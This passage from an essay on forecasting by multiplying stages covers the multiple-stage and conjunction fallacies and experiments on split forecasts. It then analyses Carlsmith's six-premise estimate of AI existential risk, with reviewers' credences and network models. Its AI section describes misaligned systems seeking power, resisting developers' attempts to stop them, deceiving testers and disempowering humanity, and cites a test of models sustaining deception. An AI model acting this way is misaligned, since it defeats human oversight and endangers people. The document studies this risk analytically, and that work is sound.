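| Ten stages at 95%, all necessary | 60% | 59% | 37% |
| Six stages at 10%, all necessary | 0.0001% | 5% | 0.0008% |
| Ten independent routes at 1%, any one sufficient | 10% | 14% | 46% |

In the first row, splitting the forecast makes it too low, as Yudkowsky described, because ten small errors in the same direction accumulate. In the second, each stage is improbable, so the errors raise the product. The product is about eight times too high, but it is much closer to the true probability than the 5% that people would give to the whole outcome. A tendency to avoid extreme numbers therefore makes staged forecasts too low only when most of the stages are likely. When the outcome is extremely improbable, this tendency can distort a one-step forecast more than a staged one.

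The third row shows the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who wants an outcome to look probable can list many routes to it and give each a modest probability. A listener may think it cautious to allow 6% for a route that deserves 1%, but ten such routes combine to give 46%. People seldom write this calculation out. More often they call a danger "disjunctive" and leave the listener to combine the routes.

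Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, gives another explanation of why lists have this effect. On their account people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and the judged probability of description A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) is the support for A, meaning the strength of the evidence that the description brings to mind. Unpacking a description into its parts can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make those possibilities more vivid, and so increase its support. When Tversky and Koehler asked students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States, the average probability for "natural causes" was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. The noise model predicts such a gap too, because three separate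 estimates each include an upward error of d where a single estimate includes only one. An error rate of 7.5% would account for the 15 points.

The effect of a list on a forecast therefore depends on whether it unpacks the ways an event could happen or the ways it could fail to happen. Silver's article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", unpacked the ways Trump might fail to win the nomination. A list of six groups of voters who might carry him to the nomination would probably have raised the estimate.

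### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that later technology can revive them. Kaufman had divided the process into about 30 things that could go wrong. He replied to the charges one by one in a blog post, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016).

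He had conditioned each probability on nothing earlier in the list having gone wrong, and had said so in a footnote. For example, his figure for his cryonics organization going out of business was the probability of that happening given that society had not collapsed. He had also considered what success at the earlier steps would imply, and gave a low probability to the simulation being too expensive because he expected computers to be very cheap by the time people could scan and simulate a preserved brain. As for optional stages, he saw one main path from preservation to revival, and put the probability of reviving the body itself, without scanning and simulation, at less than 0.1%.

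On the third charge, he conceded that the first version of his list was faulty because it contained so many entries for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. Six such entries at about 20% each would be enough, although 20% for unforeseen trouble looks modest in any one place. He had corrected this in a later version. He also denied being a motivated skeptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up.

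A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought the conditioning was still incomplete. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that he would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, it would probably be for a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. Somebody would then be more likely to develop the technology for revival, and most of the later probabilities would change too. Tracing such effects through 30 steps is daunting. Kaufman accepted that this was a weakness of staged estimates and a reason to take them less seriously, but he thought they were usually better than a single guess about something large and uncertain.

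The chain rule is a theorem, so a staged estimate can be wrong only if one of its factors is wrong or if the outcome doesn't require all the stages. Several commenters therefore disliked the word "fallacy", which lets a critic dismiss an estimate for having stages without saying which factor is mistaken. Yudkowsky's three claims are useful as a list of places to look for errors. They don't show that staged estimates are too low on average, and two examples, one of them disputed, are too few to show this.

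### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

Forecasts made in one step are subject to an error in the opposite direction. In the best-known demonstration, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman told 142 undergraduates about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable than the first, yet 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy, and thought it arose because people judged how well each description fitted Linda.

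The researchers tried hard to eliminate the conjunction error, in which people judge a conjunction more likely than one of its parts. When the first option said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, 57% still rated it more likely that she was both a bank teller and an active feminist. When students had to choose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize, 56% chose the conjunction. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error. Doctors ranking a patient's possible symptoms made it an average of 91% of the time when the conjunction paired an unlikely symptom with a typical one.

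Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in forecasts when they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The estimates averaged 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Adding the invasion made the forecast more convincing because it supplied a reason for the suspension, even though an added condition cannot make a forecast more probable.

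The Linda result is easy to reproduce. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, each person rated one version of the statement from 1 (extremely improbable) to 6 (extremely probable). "Bank teller" averaged 2.43 and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" averaged 3.38, and a second wave showed much the same gap. But Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, and warned that the results don't show how common it is. Costello and Watts cite experiments in which the error rate ranged from 10% when both parts were improbable to 85% when one was improbable and the other probable.

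Maya Bar-Hillel's experiments on compound events, published in 1973, suggest that people overestimate the probability of a chain of events. This is more useful for forecasting than the conjunction fallacy, which concerns only the order of two probabilities. Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing colored marbles and replaced the marble after each draw.

| Bet | Probability of winning |
|---|---|
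| Draw red once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times running from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred the seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to getting at least one red in seven tries, which is the reverse of the correct order. They seem to have kept their estimates for the seven draws too close to the probability of red on any one of them. In the same way, a plan made of likely steps looks safer than it is, and a danger that could arise in several unlikely ways looks smaller than it is. Calculating from the probabilities of the parts, which are known exactly here, would avoid both mistakes.

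Splitting a forecast corrects one bias and may introduce another. Tversky and Kahneman found evidence of the correction with a question about a health survey. They asked students what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher answer to the second question than to the first. When students first estimated the percentage who were over 55, only 31% made this error.

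### Asking how many out of 100

Another change to the health question reduced errors even more. When Tversky and Kahneman described a survey of 100 men and asked how many of the 100 fell into each group, the error rate dropped from 65% to 25%. Also asking how many were over 55 reduced it to 11%. They thought that a definite number of people leads respondents to picture one group inside another and see that the inner group cannot be larger.

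Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argued instead, in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, that most people who fail the Linda problem are not making a mistake about probability, because "probable" can also mean plausible or credible in ordinary language. The description of Linda would be pointless if the experimenter wanted a mathematical answer, so listeners reasonably take the question to be about how well a statement fits her. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word "probability" in the problem to someone who did not know it, and only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. Another 20 students explained "frequency" in the same way, and 54 of their 55 paraphrases were mathematical.

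They then varied the wording to find out which feature made the difference. Each version had between 18 and 25 participants.

| What participants did | Share who ranked or rated the conjunction higher |
|---|---|
| Ranked statements about Linda by "probability" | 82% to 88% |
| Estimated "probability" for Linda, picked at random from 200 similar women | 67% |
| Read about Linda, then estimated how many of 200 women like her are bank tellers | 20% |
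| The same, without the number 200 | 16% |
| Read about 200 similar women, then estimated how many are bank tellers | 0% and 13% |

Mentioning a group of 200 made little difference, whether the question asked for a probability or asked how many. Hertwig and Gigerenzer concluded that the word "frequency" accounts for most of the improvement, because it rules out the other meanings of "probability". But they attributed about 30 percentage points of the difference between the top and bottom rows to the fact that people make fewer errors when they estimate numbers than when they rank statements.

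Misunderstood words cannot be the whole explanation. Tversky and Kahneman had students bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, without using the word "probability". The students could win $25 if the sequence they chose came up during 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which can only come up if the shorter one does too. About 65% of those playing for real money chose the longer sequence, presumably because it contained more green.

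Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman later ran joint experiments to settle their disagreement, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), the three found that asking for frequencies did not remove the effect by itself. The effect disappeared when they also dropped the unrelated statements from the list and replaced "bank tellers and feminists" with clearer phrases such as "bank tellers who are feminists". The two sides still interpreted the results differently. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work with 1,032 people. They found the effect for Linda even when they asked for frequencies, and no support for the idea that people misread "and". For a second character, James, they found no effect under any wording. Asking "how many" often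 reduces the conjunction fallacy, sometimes greatly, but does not reliably eliminate it.

None of this supports the view that a credence has no meaning until it is restated as a frequency. Hertwig and Gigerenzer do mention statisticians who think probability applies only to repeated events, and who would therefore not count the usual Linda answer as an error, but their experiments test which questions people answer consistently. The participants had no statistics on women like Linda, and imagining 200 of them was enough to help them answer consistently. The resident of the river town could likewise ask herself in how many of 100 towns like hers a great flood would come, and in how many of those the council would have done nothing. That would help keep her second number below her first, even if she knew of no other town like hers and was only expressing her own degrees of belief.

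### Split forecasts against direct ones

Experiments have tested whether splitting a forecast makes it more accurate. They have used several kinds of splitting, and a chain of stages is only one of them.

The most favorable evidence comes from cases where forecasters have data on the parts. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews experiments with time series, such as monthly sales. In 1990, Robert Edmundson had people identify the long-term trend and the seasonal pattern before making a forecast. They did significantly better than people who forecast directly, and about as well as statistical methods. Kaufman's own example is the conversion funnel, which companies use to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something. If 20% of visitors open a product page, 30% of those put the product in their basket and half of those pay, 3% of visitors become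 customers. Each rate is measured only among people who passed the previous step, so it is already a conditional frequency, and nobody has to imagine that the earlier steps were passed. He reported that estimates made this way are much better than guesses at the final rate.

The evidence is thinner for one-off events. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, asked 96 people in April 2019 whether three things would happen in the next 30 days: Theresa May calling an election, the head of Coca-Cola announcing a marijuana-based drink, and Rafael Nadal playing in a hard-court tournament. The participants first gave a direct probability for each event. They then estimated the person's chance of success if they acted, and the chance of success the person would require before acting. Gomez and colleagues combined these two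 estimates using four formulas. Three gave more accurate forecasts than the participants' direct answers, and one gave less accurate forecasts.

The participants' direct forecasts often disagreed with their answers about the parts. Nearly 64% gave at least one direct forecast on the wrong side of 50% given those answers, for instance by saying that a person probably would not act while putting the chance of success above the minimum that person would require. When the participants forecast the event again at the end, after thinking about the parts, only about 13% of the inconsistent answers had become consistent. The benefit came from calculating with the parts, and it depended on choosing a suitable formula. The accuracy results are also weaker evidence than 288 forecasts would normally provide, because all the forecasts were about the same three events.

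AI forecasters can answer far more questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had language models write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and forecast the answers. On some of the questions, they also had a model research a set of subquestions before making its forecast. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The score was 0.141 without subquestions and 0.132 with them. For comparison, the scores of two leading models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, differed by 0.015 on the full set of questions. But the model researched the subquestions two days after the original research and did more work, so the gain could have come from later news or the extra work rather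 than from the splitting.

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) proposes that AI forecasters split the evidence instead of the event. The forecaster starts with prior odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each relevant factor:

final odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ.

This makes it easy to see which factor moved the forecast but, as with the witnesses to the resurrection, one can multiply the ratios only if the factors are independent given the outcome. Three news reports that each favor an event by 3 to 1 raise its probability from 10% to 75% if they are independent, but only to 25% if all three repeat a single source. Ignoring dependence tends to make the estimated probability of a chain of stages too low, but here it makes the forecast too extreme in whichever direction the evidence points.

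Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner consider splitting questions up a key to the success of the "superforecasters" in Tetlock's tournaments, and one commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that the best forecasters there did it all the time. This is some evidence against a general ban on splitting, although good forecasters may also be good at choosing when and how to split.

Splitting is most likely to help when the forecaster knows more about the parts than about the whole, and least likely to help when every part is a guess that depends on the same unknown. Donald MacGregor's 2001 review of experiments on estimating quantities similarly recommended splitting for quantities about which people are very uncertain. Each stage also adds another judgment that may be too close to the middle of the probability scale and another set of suppositions to keep in mind.

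A forecaster can check a staged estimate by working out the probability it implies after each stage. Silver's figures implied that Trump's chance would be about 3% after the first stage, 6% after the second, 12.5% after the third and 25% after the fourth. In August 2015, a forecaster could have asked whether she would give only a 25% chance to a candidate who had led through the winter, survived the first votes and outlasted most of his rivals. If she would have given him more, the later factors were too low, and she could have raised them before any of the stages happened.

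## Premise-by-premise forecasts of AI catastrophe

The best-known premise-by-premise forecast of an AI catastrophe is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He set out six premises that together lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070, gave each a credence, and multiplied the credences. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures realistically open to humanity. Extinction would be one, and Carlsmith thought that permanently losing power to AI would very probably be another.

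The worry is that an AI pursuing an objective has a reason to gain power, because power helps with almost any objective. If the objective is not the one its developers intended, the AI may resist their attempts to stop it. The argument is about "APS" systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy (advanced capability). They also make and carry out plans (agentic planning) and understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would achieve (strategic awareness). Such a system is practically aligned if its objectives never lead it to seek power in unintended ways in the situations it actually meets after release.

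| Premise (by 2070) | Supposing | Credence | All premises so far true | Catastrophe, if all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | – | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 1 | 80% | 52% | 9.9% |
| 3. Practically aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 1–2 | 40% | 20.8% | 24.7% |
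| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 1–3 | 65% | 13.5% | 38% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 1–4 | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 1–5 | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. The last column is calculated from the same credences and can be used for the check described at the end of the previous section. For example, someone who accepts all six credences must think that after power-seeking AI had caused a trillion dollars of damage, humanity would still have a 62% chance of avoiding this catastrophe.

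Carlsmith also gave reasons to doubt the premises. Premise 2 could be false if collections of narrow systems can perform most of the work. He was unsure about premise 3 because a system needs to behave well only in the situations it encounters, and because testing should expose many misaligned systems unless they deceive their testers. Premise 4 requires a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and it requires developers to have ignored or mishandled earlier, smaller incidents. Even after damage on that scale, the world might still get the problem under control.

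He also warned readers not to rely on the total. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Combining all his low figures gave about 1%, and combining all his high figures gave about 40%. The total is a product of six credences, so even small changes to them matter. Lowering every credence by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, and raising each by ten points (with the last capped at 100%) gives 12.7%.

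### What has changed since 2021

Carlsmith has since raised his 5% estimate. In May 2022, he added a note putting it above 10%, without giving new credences for the six premises. In late 2025, when he left the foundation Open Philanthropy to join the AI company Anthropic, he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). That estimate has no deadline and is not limited to the six-premise route, so it does not directly update the 5%.

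The AI systems of 2026 bear most directly on premise 1. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). His description comes close to Carlsmith's requirement of advanced capability, although an APS system must also plan and be strategically aware.

It is harder to say whether premise 2 has come true, because the report sets no threshold for "strong" incentives. In a later online exchange, one critic thought that spending more than $1 billion a year towards APS systems should count, and offered to bet that this had already happened. Another participant put the premise at 90% to 95%, because some other kind of system might be more competitive by the time anyone can build an APS system. They agreed that companies want powerful AI but disagreed about how narrowly to read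 the premise.

Somebody who now takes the first two premises as true and keeps the other four credences gets 9.9%, nearly double the original total. But the other four should probably change too, because they depend on when APS systems arrive, not just whether they do. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 allowed for the progress that alignment research might make in fifty years. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had much less time, and there will be more years before 2070 in which something can go wrong.

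One test suggested that current models keep up deceptive behavior 85% of the time. This makes premise 3 more probable, because deception can make a misaligned system look attractive to deploy. But Carlsmith would also count such behavior as a possible "warning shot", an early failure that might lead developers to act before anything worse happens. If they respond well, premise 4 becomes less probable. Current systems provide little evidence about premise 5, and premise 6 is mainly about what makes a future valuable.

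### How other people filled in the premises

Open Philanthropy asked AI safety researchers and philosophers to review the argument and give their own probabilities. It later paid Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, to collect forecasts from superforecasters. The superforecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. The table lists the reviewers by surname and gives the median of the superforecasters' final forecasts.

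| Forecaster | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for premises 4–6 together | – | – | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
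| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | unclear | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
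| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Rohin Shah, who wrote about the report in the Alignment Newsletter, chose his own figures before looking at Carlsmith's. They came to 3%, which he then raised to about 4% because he thought his figure for premise 4 was too low.

The superforecasters' medians for the premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median total is 1%. The product of the medians can differ from the median of the totals. Suppose three people judge two premises at 10% and 90%, 20% and 20%, and 90% and 10%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%, but the three totals are 9%, 4% and 9%, with a median of 9%. For the reviewers, the product is higher than the median total. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which presents a software model of the argument,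 gives their median as 9.15%. That is close to the product of their median answers to the six questions, but the median of their stated totals is about 3%.

Because a total is a product, its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of the six credences. This makes it possible to divide the spread in the totals among the premises. If pᵢ is the credence in premise i and p is the product of all six, the premise's share of the spread is

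Cov(log pᵢ, log p) / Var(log p),

and the six shares add up to 1. Nine reviewers gave a usable figure for every premise. Leaving out Thorstad, whose total is about 18,000 times smaller than the next lowest, alignment difficulty and disempowerment each account for about 25% of the spread. Timelines account for 20%, high-impact failures for 17%, catastrophe for 11% and incentives for 2%. Including Thorstad raises the combined share of alignment difficulty and disempowerment to 84%. So the reviewers disagreed most about whether aligned systems will be much harder to build and whether people could stop misaligned ones.

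The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mostly about the last two premises. Their medians for the first four multiply to about a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster, close to his 13.5%. But they thought such a disaster had only a 5% chance of leading to permanent disempowerment, where he had said 40%. They also gave only 40% to the claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, where he had said 95%. Carlsmith was less inclined to defer to them on that claim because he thought it was more a matter of philosophy than forecasting. Replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of their medians only to 0.5%, so the fifth premise accounts for more of the disagreement.

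The wording of a question also affected their answers. They gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by then. The two answers are consistent if an APS system is easier to build, since it needs to surpass humans at only some tasks. They gave a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence, if it arrives by 2070, would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Six percent of 40% is 2.4%, so the implied risk by 2200 is at least 2.4%.

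### Whether the conjunctive form lowers the answer

A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that its 5% estimate implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which the commenter thought was far too high. Carlsmith's figures do not include great confidence in any one reason for safety, since no premise has more than a 60% chance of being false, given the earlier premises. The 95% comes from combining the chances that each premise is false, so a critic has to show that some of those chances are too high or that the argument leaves out other routes to catastrophe.

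Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, made both criticisms. He expected APS systems sooner, and thought early failures wouldn't help much as warnings because governments and companies would respond badly to them. He also thought the argument had the wrong form, because catastrophe is the default and many things have to go right to prevent it. For example, somebody might have to build an aligned system and then quickly use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

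A forecast can list the steps required for catastrophe or the steps required for survival, but moderate-looking numbers lead to opposite conclusions in the two forms. If catastrophe requires six steps at 60% each, its probability is about 5%. If survival requires ten steps at 90% each, its probability is about 35%, which leaves 65% for catastrophe. Both lists may look reasonable, but at least one must contain a serious error.

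Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the argument, gave a more specific reason why the six premises might lower people's estimates. They focus readers' attention on whether one particular system will disempower humanity, but safety requires that no developer release such a system. If 20 developers each independently have a 10% chance of releasing one, the probability that at least one does is 88%, but a reader who pictures a single developer may give an estimate close to 10%. Lifland therefore wanted forecasters to estimate the chance of reaching a "win condition", a stable situation from which humanity would very probably avoid catastrophe.

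Carlsmith replied that the question of whether humanity reaches a nearly ideal future is too broad, because humanity could miss such a future through human misuse of AI, mediocre decisions or dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that the report could have put more emphasis on the need for a world in which nobody deploys a disempowering system. Lifland answered that even a forecaster interested only in obvious catastrophes has to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent them. That seems right, and a forecaster can work this out without predicting how good the future will be.

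Carlsmith had already conceded in the report that a long chain invites the errors behind the multiple-stage fallacy. But he pointed out that a short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen. To check his own figures, he rewrote the argument with three premises:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. Practically aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy (35%, supposing premise 1).
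3. Deployed, misaligned systems disempower humanity on a scale that is an existential catastrophe (20%, supposing premises 1 and 2).

The product is 4.6%, which also rounds to 5%. The shorter version should give a slightly higher answer than the original 5.1%, because it no longer requires strong incentives and so covers more cases, but the difference is small enough to attribute to rounding. He also restated both versions as lists of ways to avoid catastrophe, like the survival stories discussed earlier, and got a probability of about 95% that catastrophe is avoided.

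This is weak evidence that the form of the argument does not matter, because Carlsmith deliberately made his credences consistent across the versions and, as he admitted, was by then used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better test would give different versions to people who had seen none of them. Soares used the three-premise version and got about 77%, but he also disagreed with Carlsmith on nearly everything else, so his answer does not show what effect the form had. Kokotajlo's figures are more suggestive of an effect, since his six credences multiply to 44% but he stated a total of 65%. Part of that gap could come from catastrophes that do not satisfy all six premises.

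Carlsmith agreed that the product is only a lower limit, and would have added one or two percentage points for such catastrophes. In a later discussion he argued that premises 4 to 6 hold in practically any catastrophe of this kind, so the main exceptions are cases where premise 2 or 3 is false. For instance, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, or release an unattractive one by accident. He doubted that these cases made up more than half the risk. Even if they made up half, the total would be about 10%, still far below Soares's figure. Carlsmith and Soares disagree mostly about how difficult alignment is and how well people would respond to early failures.

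### Networks of linked questions

A single chain gives a probability for each premise given the earlier ones, but does not show what that probability depends on. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project set out to map the linked questions behind arguments about AI risk. In such a network, each question is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the answer to the first affects the answer to the second.

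The speed of AI progress is a natural node to add to Carlsmith's argument, because he thought rapid progress would leave less time to respond to warning shots. Suppose a forecaster gives very rapid progress a 30% chance and thinks it affects only premises 4 and 5.

| | Rapid progress | Slower progress | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 4, supposing 1–3 | 90% | 54% | 65% |
| Premise 5, supposing 1–4 | 70% | 19% | 40% |
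| Probability of catastrophe | 12.4% | 2.0% | 5.1% |

The average for premise 5 gives rapid progress a weight of about 42%, because a trillion-dollar disaster would be evidence of rapid progress. The total is still 5.1% with the network, but the forecaster can also use the network to calculate how much to revise that total after learning how fast progress is. With the chain, the forecaster would need new estimates for both premises to do this.

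*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents a software model with about 150 objects, built in Analytica as part of MTAIR. Users can enter their own credences for the six premises of Carlsmith's argument or choose any of the reviewers', and see the result immediately. They can also add "outside view" considerations, such as comparisons with past technologies, and decide how much weight to give these relative to the argument. The model then combines all the inputs into one credence.

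It can also replace each credence with a distribution fitted to the spread of the reviewers' answers. Adding more and more uncertainty to Carlsmith's figures lowers the median result from 5% to about 0.75%. The mean barely changes, so, as with the survey built on these premises, the lower median does not mean that the risk is lower. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* adds that the effect reverses if survival instead requires several things to go right.

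Suppose two conditions must both hold for an outcome to occur, and each independently has a chance of either 10% or 90%, equally likely. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so the median risk of catastrophe is 9% if the outcome is catastrophe and 91% if it is survival. Two forecasters with the same uncertainty could therefore each cite it in support of opposite conclusions, as long as both reported medians. The mean risks are 25% and 75%, the same as if every chance were known to be 50%.

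Despite its extra nodes, the model still treats the six premises' uncertainties as independent. Like Bates's simulations, it therefore misses any correlation between them, though a network should be good at showing such connections. Its makers also hoped that a shared model would help opponents find where they disagree. They had seen this happen in a dispute about old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, where 20 of 22 organizations agreed on a plan after working with a model. That is encouraging, although the costs of removing an oil platform are much easier to measure than the probability of losing control of AI.

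Another proposal is to automate the first step by having a language model read an argument, list its claims and draw the arrows between them. This could save a great deal of work and make it easier to compare many authors. But a written argument rarely contains all the numbers that a network needs. Six premises need 63 probabilities, by the same count that gave seven for three premises. Carlsmith's chain supplies six, each assuming that all earlier premises are true. These are enough to calculate the probability that all six premises hold, but not the probability of catastrophe when, say, incentives are weak. Software can leave the other 57 blank, prompt someone to enter them or generate them without support from the text, and the finished diagram may not show which of these happened.

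### Belief and plausibility

All these models produce a probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that a single probability doesn't show how much of a forecast rests on evidence and how much on ignorance. The report, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, proposes giving two numbers instead, belief (the strength of the evidence for a claim) and plausibility (1 minus the strength of the evidence against it).

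Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that the next roll shows a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen faces could also have stars. If you had to name a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the faces you have seen.

An expert divides a total weight of 1 into three parts: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the corresponding probability as C / (C + N), so experts with very different amounts of evidence can get the same probability. It is 25% both for an expert with plenty of evidence, mostly against a catastrophe (C = 0.25, N = 0.75, I = 0), and for one who knows almost nothing (C = 0.001, N = 0.003, I = 0.996).

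Lohn uses this to reinterpret a study in which AI skeptics gave a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and a "concerned" group gave 25%. Both groups could have a belief of 0.0005 in catastrophe if the skeptics had a lot of evidence against it (N = 0.4995) and the concerned group had almost none (N = 0.0015). They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe. This is arithmetically possible, but the groups' stated reasons suggest that they also disagree about the case for it, since only the concerned group was persuaded by the argument that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones extinct.

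Lohn uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics for combining incomplete evidence, to combine experts' judgments. Suppose expert A has C = 0.2, N = 0.3 and I = 0.5, and expert B has C = 0.1, N = 0.6 and I = 0.3. Multiplying each of A's weights by each of B's gives nine products.

| | B: catastrophe (0.1) | B: no catastrophe (0.6) | B: ignorance (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.2) | 0.02, catastrophe | 0.12, conflict | 0.06, catastrophe |
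| A: no catastrophe (0.3) | 0.03, conflict | 0.18, no catastrophe | 0.09, no catastrophe |
| A: ignorance (0.5) | 0.05, catastrophe | 0.30, no catastrophe | 0.15, ignorance |

When one expert is ignorant, the other's evidence determines the cell's outcome. The products add up to 0.13 for catastrophe, 0.57 against, 0.15 for ignorance and 0.15 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.15, which gives a belief of 0.15 and a plausibility of 0.33. Yager's rule instead adds the conflict to ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.13 and a plausibility of 0.43.

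The result depends heavily on how an analyst reads the experts' statements. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. If the remaining weight represents ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 0.32 and a plausibility of 1. If it represents confidence that none will occur, both numbers are 0.042. That is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats each expert as having independently found evidence against catastrophe, starting from even odds.

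AI experts have mostly read the same arguments, so their judgments are rarely independent in this way. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which finds a compromise between their judgments. If neither expert admits any ignorance, the compromise is again the geometric mean of their odds, so 15% and 20% combine to about 17%.

Dempster's rule has a well-known weakness when experts strongly disagree, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh demonstrated with two doctors' diagnoses. The same problem can arise with AI forecasts. Suppose one expert assigns 99% to AI progress stopping before AI becomes dangerous and 1% to catastrophe, while another assigns 99% to dangerously powerful AI arriving but being aligned and 1% to catastrophe. Only one of these three outcomes can happen, so every product counts as conflict except the one for catastrophe,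 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dividing it by 1 − 0.9999, where 0.9999 is the total conflict, gives a combined belief in catastrophe of 1, although each expert assigned it only 1%.

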